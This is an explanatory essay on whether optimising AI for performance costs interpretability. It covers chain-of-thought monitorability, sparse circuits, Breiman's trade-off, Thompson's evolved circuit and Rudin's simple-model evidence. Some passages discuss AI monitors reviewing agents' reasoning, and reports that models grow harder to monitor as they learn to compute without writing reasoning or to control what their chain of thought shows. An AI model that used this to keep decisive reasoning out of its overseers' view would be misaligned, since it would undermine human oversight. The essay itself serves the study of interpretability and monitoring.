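# Why tuning AI for performance can make it harder to understand

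## What performance, interpretability and legibility mean

The interpretability of an AI system is how far people can work out, from its internals, why it does what it does. How interpretable modern systems are is an open question, because nobody writes the rules they follow. Developers build a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure then sets the weights so that the network scores well on some measure of performance, usually one that covers only results. Researchers disagree about whether tuning a system this way makes it harder to understand, and whether good performance requires that difficulty. Some of this disagreement is substantive, but some arises because researchers use the same words for different things.

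### How training works

A language model starts out by learning to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the penalty for predicting badly:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

If a network gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69; if it gave a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss.

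*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this procedure produces. It calls the procedure "much simpler and less interpretable" than a set of techniques aimed at specific abilities. Performance on this measure is improving quickly. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since.

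Training a model only to predict text produces one that continues text. To make it reason, developers commonly train it on long worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a recipe that *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) outlines. Before answering, the model writes text called a chain of thought. A program then checks the answer against a key or, if the answer is code, runs it against tests. Training makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. This is called outcome-based reinforcement learning because the reward depends only on the final result, so a tidy derivation and a page of half-words earn the same reward if both end in the right number. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) therefore treats the chain of thought as one more internal representation, which the network learns because it helps produce the output.

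### Internals, reasoning and answers

Suppose four friends ask an AI assistant to add a 20 percent tip to an $84 restaurant bill and split it. The assistant may first write that the tip is $16.80, the total $100.80 and a quarter of the total $25.20, then answer "$25.20 each". Anyone can follow both the steps and the answer. However, the network produced each digit through billions of multiplications, and nobody at the table could say how it did the arithmetic. If the assistant writes nothing before answering, the answer is just as clear, but all the work happens inside the network, where nobody can read it. A spreadsheet doing the same job would also write no reasoning, yet its internals would be perfectly readable.

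A person may want to understand a model's internals, its chain of thought or its finished answer. Interpretability concerns the internals, while legibility is how easily a person can follow the chain of thought or the answer. A related term, monitorability, is about catching problems. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses an earlier definition, by which a model is more monitorable the better an observer can pick out certain facts about what it does, for instance whether an action will cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically give this job to an advanced AI agent, which reviews both the actions and the reasoning text of another agent.

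A chain of thought can be legible without being monitorable. It may be fluent English and still omit the consideration that determined the model's decision. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can compute in its internal representations as well as in words. A model's no-CoT capability is what it can do without writing a chain of thought, and the more it has, the less it needs to write down. For now, written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. In almost every setting that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* covered, monitors that read it did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

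### Features and circuits

A network computes in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Most neurons, which are the individual entries in these lists, don't stand for a single thing, and this makes the network harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that single neurons often respond to several concepts that a human would see as unrelated. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

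A feature is the network's representation of a concept, usually a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues count a pattern that coincides with a concept as a feature only if strengthening or weakening the pattern also changes the associated behaviour.

A circuit is the small part of a network that carries out one particular behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete example. The researchers trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, then looked for the part of one model that closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. This circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer contains one neuron that is active on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component,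 called an attention head, moves information between positions in the text. It uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. To check such circuits, the researchers froze everything outside them at its average value, and the models still did the tasks. When they removed the circuits and left the rest, performance fell sharply.

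### Built to be read, or explained afterwards

A model is interpretable by design when people can read its computation without a separate explainer. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model that other tools produce after training. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a causal test of whether changing the part that people can read also changes the model's output.

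A model might price houses by adding up one curve for floor area, another for age and so on. These curves are the model, so changing the age curve changes the prices. An opaque model can be studied with a tool that varies its inputs, records the outputs and fits a simple approximation to them. This approximation is separate from the model, and changing it has no effect on the model's prices. It may be useful, but it can also be wrong about the model, and inspecting the model would not reveal the error.

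Concept bottleneck models pass the causal test in a different way. One part of the network predicts concepts that people have labelled in advance, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and a second part can use only those concepts to reach the answer. If the labels leave out something the task needs, accuracy falls. Some versions add a side channel for unlabelled information, which recovers performance but makes the model less transparent.

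Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put the general idea into one formula. Training should minimise

average loss + C × interpretability penalty

possibly subject to hard constraints as well, such as a limit on the form of the model. The constant C sets how much loss the developer will accept for a more readable model. Ordinary language-model training amounts to setting C to zero. Even then the outcome may be readable, since many different models can have nearly the same loss (those within a small margin of the best form the Rashomon set), but if so it is by luck or by some side effect of training.

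The formula doesn't specify what the penalty should measure. Rudin and colleagues doubt that a single best definition exists. For tabular data, using few variables is usually part of being interpretable, but a model that classified photographs from a handful of pixels would be sparse and no easier to understand.

### Measuring it

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues measured interpretability by circuit size. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of some Python code, and for each task they stripped the model down to the smallest part that still reached a set loss. The score is the average number of connections left across the tasks. Their sparse models needed circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same overall loss. This measure is useful because a computer can apply it to any model. But Gao and colleagues call it only a proxy,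 and on harder tasks some nodes in their circuits still mixed several concepts.

A human prediction test is closer to what most people mean by understanding. Barez and colleagues define it as the gain in accuracy when people use an explanation to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. If they are right 60 percent of the time without the explanation and 75 percent with it, the gain is 15 percentage points. The quotation-mark study includes an informal example. One of its circuits determines how to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. However, formal tests with people are slow and expensive, and an explanation that helps a specialist may not help a doctor.

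Another method compares a model's internal activity with concepts that people have labelled. The comparison is easy to score, but it covers only those labelled concepts, and networks may use others that have no human name.

Researchers can also ask several readers to describe the same feature, or to rate the same passage of reasoning, and see how well they agree. Agreement is weak evidence of truth, because readers can agree on an account that is plausible but wrong. Barez and colleagues criticize current practice for rewarding persuasive explanations over faithful ones. Proposals for assessing written reasoning have the same problem and ask for several scores. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls for tests of clarity, coherence and faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers for two indicators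 of the quality of the text (naturalness and faithfulness) and two of how well monitoring works (detection and uplift).

No single measure of interpretability is enough, because the qualities people want from an explanation conflict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists faithfulness to the computation, legibility to humans and breadth across examples, and warns that pushing harder for sparse features can make them look cleaner while losing information that a faithful account needs. A method can therefore score higher while describing the model less accurately. Results are more reliable when different kinds of measures agree. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have an explanation, rather than counting connections, and sparse models again did much better than dense ones.

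### The capability-interpretability frontier

We can define a trade-off using one measure of performance and one of interpretability. The capability-interpretability frontier is the best interpretability obtainable at each level of capability with a given method and budget. Here are four imaginary models that cost the same to train; lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Loss | Average circuit size (connections) |
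|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 400 |
| B | 2.2 | 100 |
| C | 2.3 | 150 |
| D | 2.5 | 25 |

Model C is not on the frontier, because B is better on both measures. A developer who has C can get a model that is both more capable and easier to read, though finding it takes some effort. A developer who has B can get smaller circuits only by accepting D's higher loss, or lower loss only by accepting A's larger circuits. If a bigger budget or a better method produced a model with a loss of 2.0 and 100 connections, the frontier would move.

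Gao and colleagues found that forcing more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made it more readable but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Their sparse models were sixteen times more readable than dense models at the same loss, but needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability.

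### Three claims that share a name

People who say that performance costs interpretability may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The same-budget claim is that, for equal resources, a readable model performs worse. It can be tested by training two models with the same computation and data, one of them under a readability constraint. The extra computation that sparse models need supports the claim for that method. Rudin and colleagues reject it as a general rule, saying there is no scientific evidence for such a rule once people use what they learn from a readable model to fix the data and the design. The claim also applies to written reasoning. In OpenAI's evaluation, a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but it used more computation when it ran.

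The within-training claim is that a model becomes less readable as its training goes on. Testing it means comparing saved copies of the same model from different points in training. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, at the scale used at the time, did not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully. This finding and the same-budget claim could both be right, because requiring a model to be readable can lower its performance even if ordinary training doesn't make it less readable.

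Another claim is that each new generation of models is less readable than the last. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. It bases this on two measures it calls imperfect proxies, which are how capable a model is without a chain of thought and how far it can control what appears in one. In December, AISI reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Neither contradicts OpenAI's earlier result about reinforcement learning, because a new generation differs from the old one in much more than the length of its training.

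That also makes the claim about change across generations the hardest to attribute to performance. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing their reasoning down, which would tie the decline to capability itself. The work on looped language models tests a rival explanation, that the cause is an architecture that runs the same layers repeatedly and so allows more unwritten computation per token. If so, a developer could in principle return to the old architecture and give up whatever performance the new one had added, whereas lower loss is not a component that a developer could remove.

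## The case that training for results makes AI systems opaque

The idea that accuracy and readability conflict is older than language models. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this conflict the Occam dilemma and wrote, "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors."

Breiman's main example was the decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. In the late 1970s he used one to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts, and explained the tree to an audience of state judges. One branch separated District N, where cases took longer, from the other districts. Breiman didn't comment on this, but on the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

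A random forest grows 50 or 100 decision trees on the same data, with some randomness in how it builds each one, and predicts whatever most of the trees predict. Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten data sets. On printed letters, the single tree was wrong 12.4 percent of the time and the forest 3.4 percent. On breast tumours, the error rate fell from 5.9 percent to 2.9 percent. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because the votes of 100 trees are so hard to follow.

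Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the result. He thought a readable model that predicts badly could give a misleading explanation. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, logistic regression, a standard readable method, was wrong about survival 17.4 percent of the time, and its coefficients indicated that two variables mattered most. A regression using only those two was wrong 22.9 percent of the time, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives (20.6 percent). A random forest was wrong 12.3 percent of the time and identified two other variables, either of which alone gave an error rate of 14.3 percent, so the readable model had pointed doctors to the wrong variables.

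These results show that certain opaque methods beat certain readable ones, but not that they would have beaten the best readable model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that Breiman considered only linear models and unoptimised trees. The advantage also varied a great deal. On diabetes data, the forest's error was 24.2 percent and the tree's was 25.3 percent. We need some reason beyond Breiman's examples to expect a general conflict between performance and readability.

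### Readability as a constraint

One reason is close to a tautology. Suppose a developer can pick any model from a large set, and then has to pick from only the readable ones. The best model may no longer be available, and the restriction adds no new model to replace it. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, write this as an inequality:

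lowest error among all models ≤ lowest error among readable models

Error here means the probability that a model misclassifies a new input. Every readable model also belongs to the full set of models, so the lowest error in the full set can't be higher than the lowest error among readable models. This proof holds for any definition of "readable", a term the field has never agreed on how to define.

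The best interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall, but this is true of any subset of models, even those saved on a Tuesday. The two could also be equally accurate, so the argument doesn't establish a trade-off without another premise. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that premise directly, which is that none of the accurate models is interpretable. Whether this holds depends on the task and the models under consideration.

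Researchers disagree about how often the trade-off between performance and interpretability holds. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes readable models as fundamentally limited because they can express fewer relationships. But it also says that the best choice in science is often the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough, and that extra expressiveness doesn't help with such problems. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls the trade-off "an artefact of model design" and reports interpretable language models that match equivalent opaque ones.

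The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues that requiring machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from computationally irreducible processes, whose outcomes can be found only by running every step (summarised in Cheng, 2026, *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*). If good performance depends on such processes, understandable models will perform worse. However, the argument needs evidence that the tasks people care about involve irreducible processes, and showing that such processes exist somewhere doesn't provide it.

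The inequality also compares the best possible models, which training may not find. Suppose the best model overall is wrong 5 percent of the time and the best readable one 6 percent. With little data, searching the full set of models might overfit and produce one that is wrong 9 percent of the time, while searching the smaller, readable set produces one that is wrong 7 percent of the time. The readable model is then more accurate, even though the inequality holds. Dziugaite and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, this advantage disappears as training data grows, because each search approaches the best model in its set.

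Readability can also cost computing time instead of accuracy. Consider a rule for approving loans:

(employed AND no debts) OR (owns a home AND over 30) OR (has a guarantor)

A person can easily read a three-part rule of this form, but Dziugaite and colleagues point out that finding an accurate one is computationally hard. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm can do it in manageable time as the number of facts about each applicant grows.

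The same rule can also be written as a list of conditions, all of which an applicant must meet. Each condition takes one fact from each bracket, such as "employed OR owns a home OR has a guarantor". This example needs only four conditions, but with 20 yes-or-no facts there are 64,000 possible conditions, and the list can become very long. An algorithm allowed to return such a list can find an accurate one quickly, although it needs more training examples. The two forms approve exactly the same people, so using the list makes the search faster but doesn't improve accuracy.

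In practice, readable models can take more computation to produce. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that GOSDT, a method for building decision trees, produced much sparser trees than the usual method but took up to 100 times as long. Gao and colleagues also needed extra computation for their sparse language models. For a company with a fixed budget, this still means worse performance, since it could have used that computation to lower the loss. Better algorithms can reduce the extra computation, but they can't help if no accurate, readable model exists.

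### Indifference, and a circuit nobody designed

The constraint argument is about developers who insist on readable models. Most don't, and their systems are still hard to read. The usual explanation is that the reward doesn't depend on readability. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Gamburd says of AI-written proofs that nothing in the training "prefers a legible proof to an illegible one".

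Two systems that produce the same outputs earn the same reward, however different they are inside. If one working solution in a thousand is readable, and training is equally likely to reach any of them, then the developer gets an unreadable system 999 times out of 1,000. This can happen even if nobody wants it and readability doesn't hurt performance.

Researchers saw this happen in the 1990s, when some began using artificial evolution to produce electronic circuits. They generated random circuits, tested them, and bred new ones from those that worked best. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, recommend judging such a circuit "according to what it does, not how it does it". Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, took this approach about as far as it could go. His 1997 paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes an attempt to evolve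 a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to wire 100 cells of a chip that a computer can reconfigure. Each candidate circuit was a string of 1,800 bits that specified all the wiring, and he started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip and played it ten half-second bursts, each at one of two tones. The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltage during one tone and during the other. The algorithm copied the best circuit unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining and slightly mutating circuits from the current generation, with higher scorers more likely to be parents. The score measured neither the circuit's layout nor whether an engineer could understand it.

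The task would have been trivial with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, and many people thought the cells alone could never measure anything that long. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. The experiment took two to three weeks.

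Thompson then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, to find out which ones mattered, and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet when he fixed one of them the circuit almost stopped working. Thompson suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also made errors when the chip was much hotter or colder than it had been during evolution, and the best design lost about 7 percent of its score when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

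Engineers can usually explain a circuit because other engineers designed it to be manageable. At each level of the design, they break the system into parts and limit how the parts can affect one another. Without those limits, Thompson writes, a designer would have to consider the physics of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Evolution could work without these limits because it tested real circuits. The chip's makers intended its cells as digital switches, but the evolved circuit used them as analogue components, in feedback loops that a digital designer would avoid.

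Later analysis explained much of the circuit, but not all of it. The output settled within 200 nanoseconds of the end of each pulse, at a level that depended on the pulse's length, yet engineers could detect no activity in the circuit during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. The engineers worked out how the feedback loops amplified some small initial difference into a steady output, but they never established what that difference was. They also found that the unconnected cells were altering delays in nearby signals. People can sometimes answer an important safety question about a system without fully understanding it. In this case, the engineers could show that the circuit was very unlikely to fail after running for a long time, because every pulse reset it.

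Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports a case similar to Thompson's, in which two other researchers, Bird and Layzell, often could not figure out how the circuits from their own evolution experiment worked.

These cases show that training without regard for readability can produce opaque systems, but not how often it does. To conclude that it often does, we must also assume that readable solutions are rare among those training actually reaches. But training may favour simple solutions for reasons unrelated to readability. Thompson suspected that this happened in his own experiment. Evolution of this kind tends to favour circuits that random mutations rarely break, and a circuit that relies on fewer cells has fewer places to break. Gordon and Bentley describe pattern-recognition hardware whose developers added a preference for short descriptions so that it would work better on new data.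 Such pressures could also make a system easier to understand, but they don't guarantee it. Thompson's circuit was very small, and the people who analysed it still couldn't fully explain it.

Training that ignores readability also differs from training that pushes against it. If readable and unreadable solutions earn the same reward, a developer could add a slight preference for the readable ones without losing performance. Readability has to reduce performance only if unreadable solutions work better, not if they are merely more common. Thompson believed that his circuit did work better, because it could exploit every physical property of the chip. He thought a human design would have needed significantly more silicon.

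But some of that advantage came from the narrow test. A circuit that relies on the quirks of one patch of silicon scores well only when it is tested on that patch. Thompson proposed evolving the next circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, which would penalise reliance on such quirks. A broader test can therefore remove some strange solutions even if it doesn't reward readability, although the remaining ones may be just as hard to understand.

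### Concepts that people lack

Thompson's circuit was hard to explain even though its task was easy. Systems that outperform people raise a further problem, because human vocabulary covers only the distinctions that people have noticed and found useful. A system that predicts better than any person is probably responding to some distinctions that people have missed. An explanation in ordinary words will leave these out, so it will fail in exactly the cases where the system is better than we are. Gamburd expects this to happen in mathematics, with proofs too alien for anyone to understand in a lifetime.

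Cheng makes the most ambitious version of this argument, as a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that people can fully explain a large language model. Then some set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on every input.
2. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a kind of program common in the 1980s that applied if-then rules taken from interviews with experts.
3. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
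4. So no such set of rules can describe everything that a language model does.

Cheng concludes that the valuable part of a language model is "precisely identical to the unexplainable part", since expert systems could already do the rest.

Cheng uses an old Chinese story about a butcher called Cook Ding to explain why training for results makes AI systems opaque. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pushed, which depends on the angle of his wrist. Cheng argues that no list of separate rules can capture quantities that all depend on one another continuously, and that a language model is full of such quantities. Similarly, people can see that a watermelon is shaped more like a cantaloupe than a banana, even though no geometrical term describes its shape exactly.

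The argument is weakest where it moves from rules in general to expert systems. The expert systems of the 1980s contained the rules that experts could state and programmers could write down. Their failure shows that those rules were not enough, but it is little evidence about rules that nobody had found. In one sense, a language model's weights and the arithmetic that uses them are already a complete set of rules for the model, but that set is far too long to read. The argument therefore needs the premise that no description short enough for people to use would capture what the model does well.

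Cheng rejects this reading and says the obstacle is the mismatch between words and continuous quantities, not length. But people do explain systems whose parts all affect one another. Every planet pulls on every other continuously, and Newton's law of gravitation describes all of these pulls in one line. Cheng is right that Newtonian mechanics is only an approximation, but it still explains the orbits.

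The argument also treats explanation as all or nothing. Cheng cites the Complexity Gap Theorem, under which any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. Such an explanation can still be very useful, especially if people know which inputs it gets wrong. Cheng accepts that partial explanations matter, and says interpretability researchers should focus on narrowing the most dangerous blind spots.

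People can also learn new concepts, so a system stays opaque only if nobody could teach us its unfamiliar distinctions. Some are easy to teach. Breiman ran a random forest on the records of 345 patients with liver problems. The data put all the patients with severe malfunction in one class, but using the forest's measure of similarity, he found that they fell into two groups, one with high scores on three of the blood tests and one with low scores on the same three. Those records had only six variables, however, and a distinction inside a language model may depend on thousands.

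## The case that accurate models can usually be simple

Requiring a model to be readable can't raise the best possible accuracy, but the loss may be too small to measure. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this is normal for many problems. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She had worked on predictions in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had never found a high-stakes decision that needed a black box, meaning a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

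Rudin therefore suggests that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would let companies introduce a black box but make them report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

One of Rudin's examples is this complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

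1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in records from Broward County, Florida. On those records, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and that needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries, about 73 percent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. These results are a good argument against COMPAS but weak evidence about the trade-off, because experts designed COMPAS by hand instead of training it for accuracy. Rudin's broader and more relevant finding is that standard machine learning methods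 also seem to predict reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

### What counts as simple

Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which allows much better models than the ones Breiman compared with random forests.

The smallest simple models are scorecards, which add up a few whole-number points. One that Rudin reproduces predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. Its five items include one point for two or more prior arrests, one point for being 18 to 24 at release and minus one for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, a predicted risk of 73.1 percent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a predicted risk of 26.9 percent.

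Additive models, like the earlier one for house prices, use a curve for each variable instead of points. In a linear model, the contribution of age has to be a straight line, but a curve can show that the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. As Rudin and colleagues point out, every scorecard is a linear model and every linear model is an additive one. The best additive model is therefore at least as accurate as the best linear model, and people can still read it one curve at a time.

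Better algorithms have also improved decision trees. Breiman's 1984 method chooses each split separately and never checks whether a different set of splits would give a better tree overall. Newer algorithms search for the best small tree. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) says that the 1984 method rarely finds any of the near-best trees, even when it is run many times on different samples of the data.

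### Why there might be many good models

Rudin's explanation for the missing trade-off uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model *f* in some class for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Here L is the loss, f* is the model with the lowest loss in the class, and ε is the extra loss we will accept. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, measure L on the training data. Their Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls inside the set. If this ratio is large, the set may well include a readable model.

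Measurement error gives one reason to accept some extra loss. Suppose a boosted-tree model, which adds up hundreds of small trees, gets 80 percent of 1,000 test cases right. The standard error of that estimate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. A scorecard that gets 79 percent right may therefore be no worse. Since both models face the same cases, we can make a sharper comparison by counting only the cases where one is right and the other is wrong. If the boosted trees win 60 of these and the scorecard wins 50, the difference is 10 cases and its standard error is about 10.5, so it could easily be luck. But if the models differ on only 10 cases and the boosted trees win all of them, luck is an unlikely explanation.

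However, failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. With 100,000 test cases, the standard error falls to 0.13 points, so a real gap of one point would be obvious. With a gap that size, a lender that used the worse model on a million applicants would make 10,000 more mistakes.

Noise in the outcomes also makes large Rashomon sets more likely. An outcome is noisy if the recorded facts don't settle it, as when two borrowers with identical records behave differently and only one repays. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) sets out the argument in four steps:

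1. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from one sample of data to another.
2. A complicated model then fits the accidents of its training sample and does worse on new data.
3. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. A larger share of that simpler class performs about equally well.

The third step depends on what analysts decide to do when they see a model overfit. The paper proves a direct link between noise and the Rashomon ratio for one case, ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients. In that proof, the noise is in the input variables and has the same effect as a stronger penalty.

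Semenova and colleagues then argue that a large set of good models will contain simple ones. They start with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of all the models. If one model in 100 is good and the sample contains 460 models, the chance that none is good is 0.99^460, or about 1 percent.

In practice, simple models aren't a random sample, so the main theorem uses distance instead. It represents each model as a point, with similar models close together, and assumes that every good complicated model has a simple model within a distance δ. If the Rashomon set has room for several separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains its own simple model. A set with room for 50 balls therefore contains at least 50 simple models.

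The theorem assumes that the simple models are spread throughout the larger class, so that every good model is close to a simple one. It also assumes a smooth loss, so that similar models have similar losses, and a Rashomon set large enough to contain the balls. Semenova and colleagues say most of these conditions are hard to verify in practice.

Much of the conclusion follows from the first two assumptions alone. If moving a distance δ changes the loss by at most K × δ, then the simple model nearest to f* is at most K × δ worse than f*, however many other good models there are. This bound is useful only if δ is small, and δ can be large when a problem has many variables. Semenova and colleagues cite a result for functions that divide the data into N regions and make one constant prediction in each, as a decision tree does. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is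 the number of variables. Halving that error takes 4 times as many regions with two variables, but 1,024 times as many with ten. Real data often need far fewer regions than this worst-case guarantee implies, but we can't know from the theorem whether a seven-leaf tree will be enough, so we have to try it.

### Tests on tables of data

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition with 23 facts about each borrower's credit history. It asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it, since the organisers didn't expect a readable model to be accurate enough. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues report these results from ten test samples:

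| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% ± 2.0 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% ± 2.3 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Support vector machine (straight boundary) | 72.0% ± 2.9 |
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 |

The top model is readable. It groups related facts, such as those about late payments, into small models and combines their scores. On the same data, an optimised tree with only seven leaves reached about 72 percent after 8.1 seconds of computing, and an additive model with 11 variables did about as well.

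Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac (now FICO) had told Breiman much the same in 2001. Rudin recounts that Hoadley tried many ways of making a credit scorecard more complicated, but none improved its test results, and the scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but other evidence from the period supported Hoadley. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets.

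Credit default is a very noisy outcome, so we also need broader comparisons. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. The best at predicting a number were explainable boosting machines, which build additive models out of small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Linear models were among the worst at this. Most methods performed about equally well at choosing between two categories. The study included no opaque models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable one, but it suggests that anyone who tests only linear models may overestimate the loss.

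*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared an additive model with opaque ones on a benchmark of 300 datasets. The additive model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories, without having its settings tuned for each dataset. It used a curve for each variable and a surface for every pair of variables, and a version with only the curves did less well. With 20 variables there would be 190 surfaces, so people could look at any one of them, but the whole model would not fit on an index card.

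In early trials, adding combinations of three variables brought no significant improvement. Still, some problems depend on many variables at once, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on these.

Most benchmarks choose test cases at random, so the test data closely resemble the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues also ran a harder test, cutting a region out of each dataset, training models on the rest and testing them on the removed region. They measured R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. Their additive model lost less R² than boosted trees on 18 of 22 datasets. The average advantage was 0.25, though two datasets contributed more than half of it. A readable model that comes 11th on a standard benchmark may therefore compare better with other models on data unlike its training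 data.

### The new tabular models

In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and could not. Since then, a new kind of neural network has reached the top of benchmarks for data in tables. These tabular foundation models are first trained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. They take in the labelled rows of a new table and predict the missing labels without further training.

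Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard that compares models on 51 datasets picked by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, with a default random forest set at 1,000. A model with a 400-point lead over another should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. Linear models, the simplest kind of readable model, were far behind boosted trees and neural networks. The leaderboard also includes explainable boosting machines. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its strongest version beat every model from outside its own family by more than 200 points, which means winning at least three times in four. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that the foundation model LimiX-2-1016 had reached 1,998 by November 2026.

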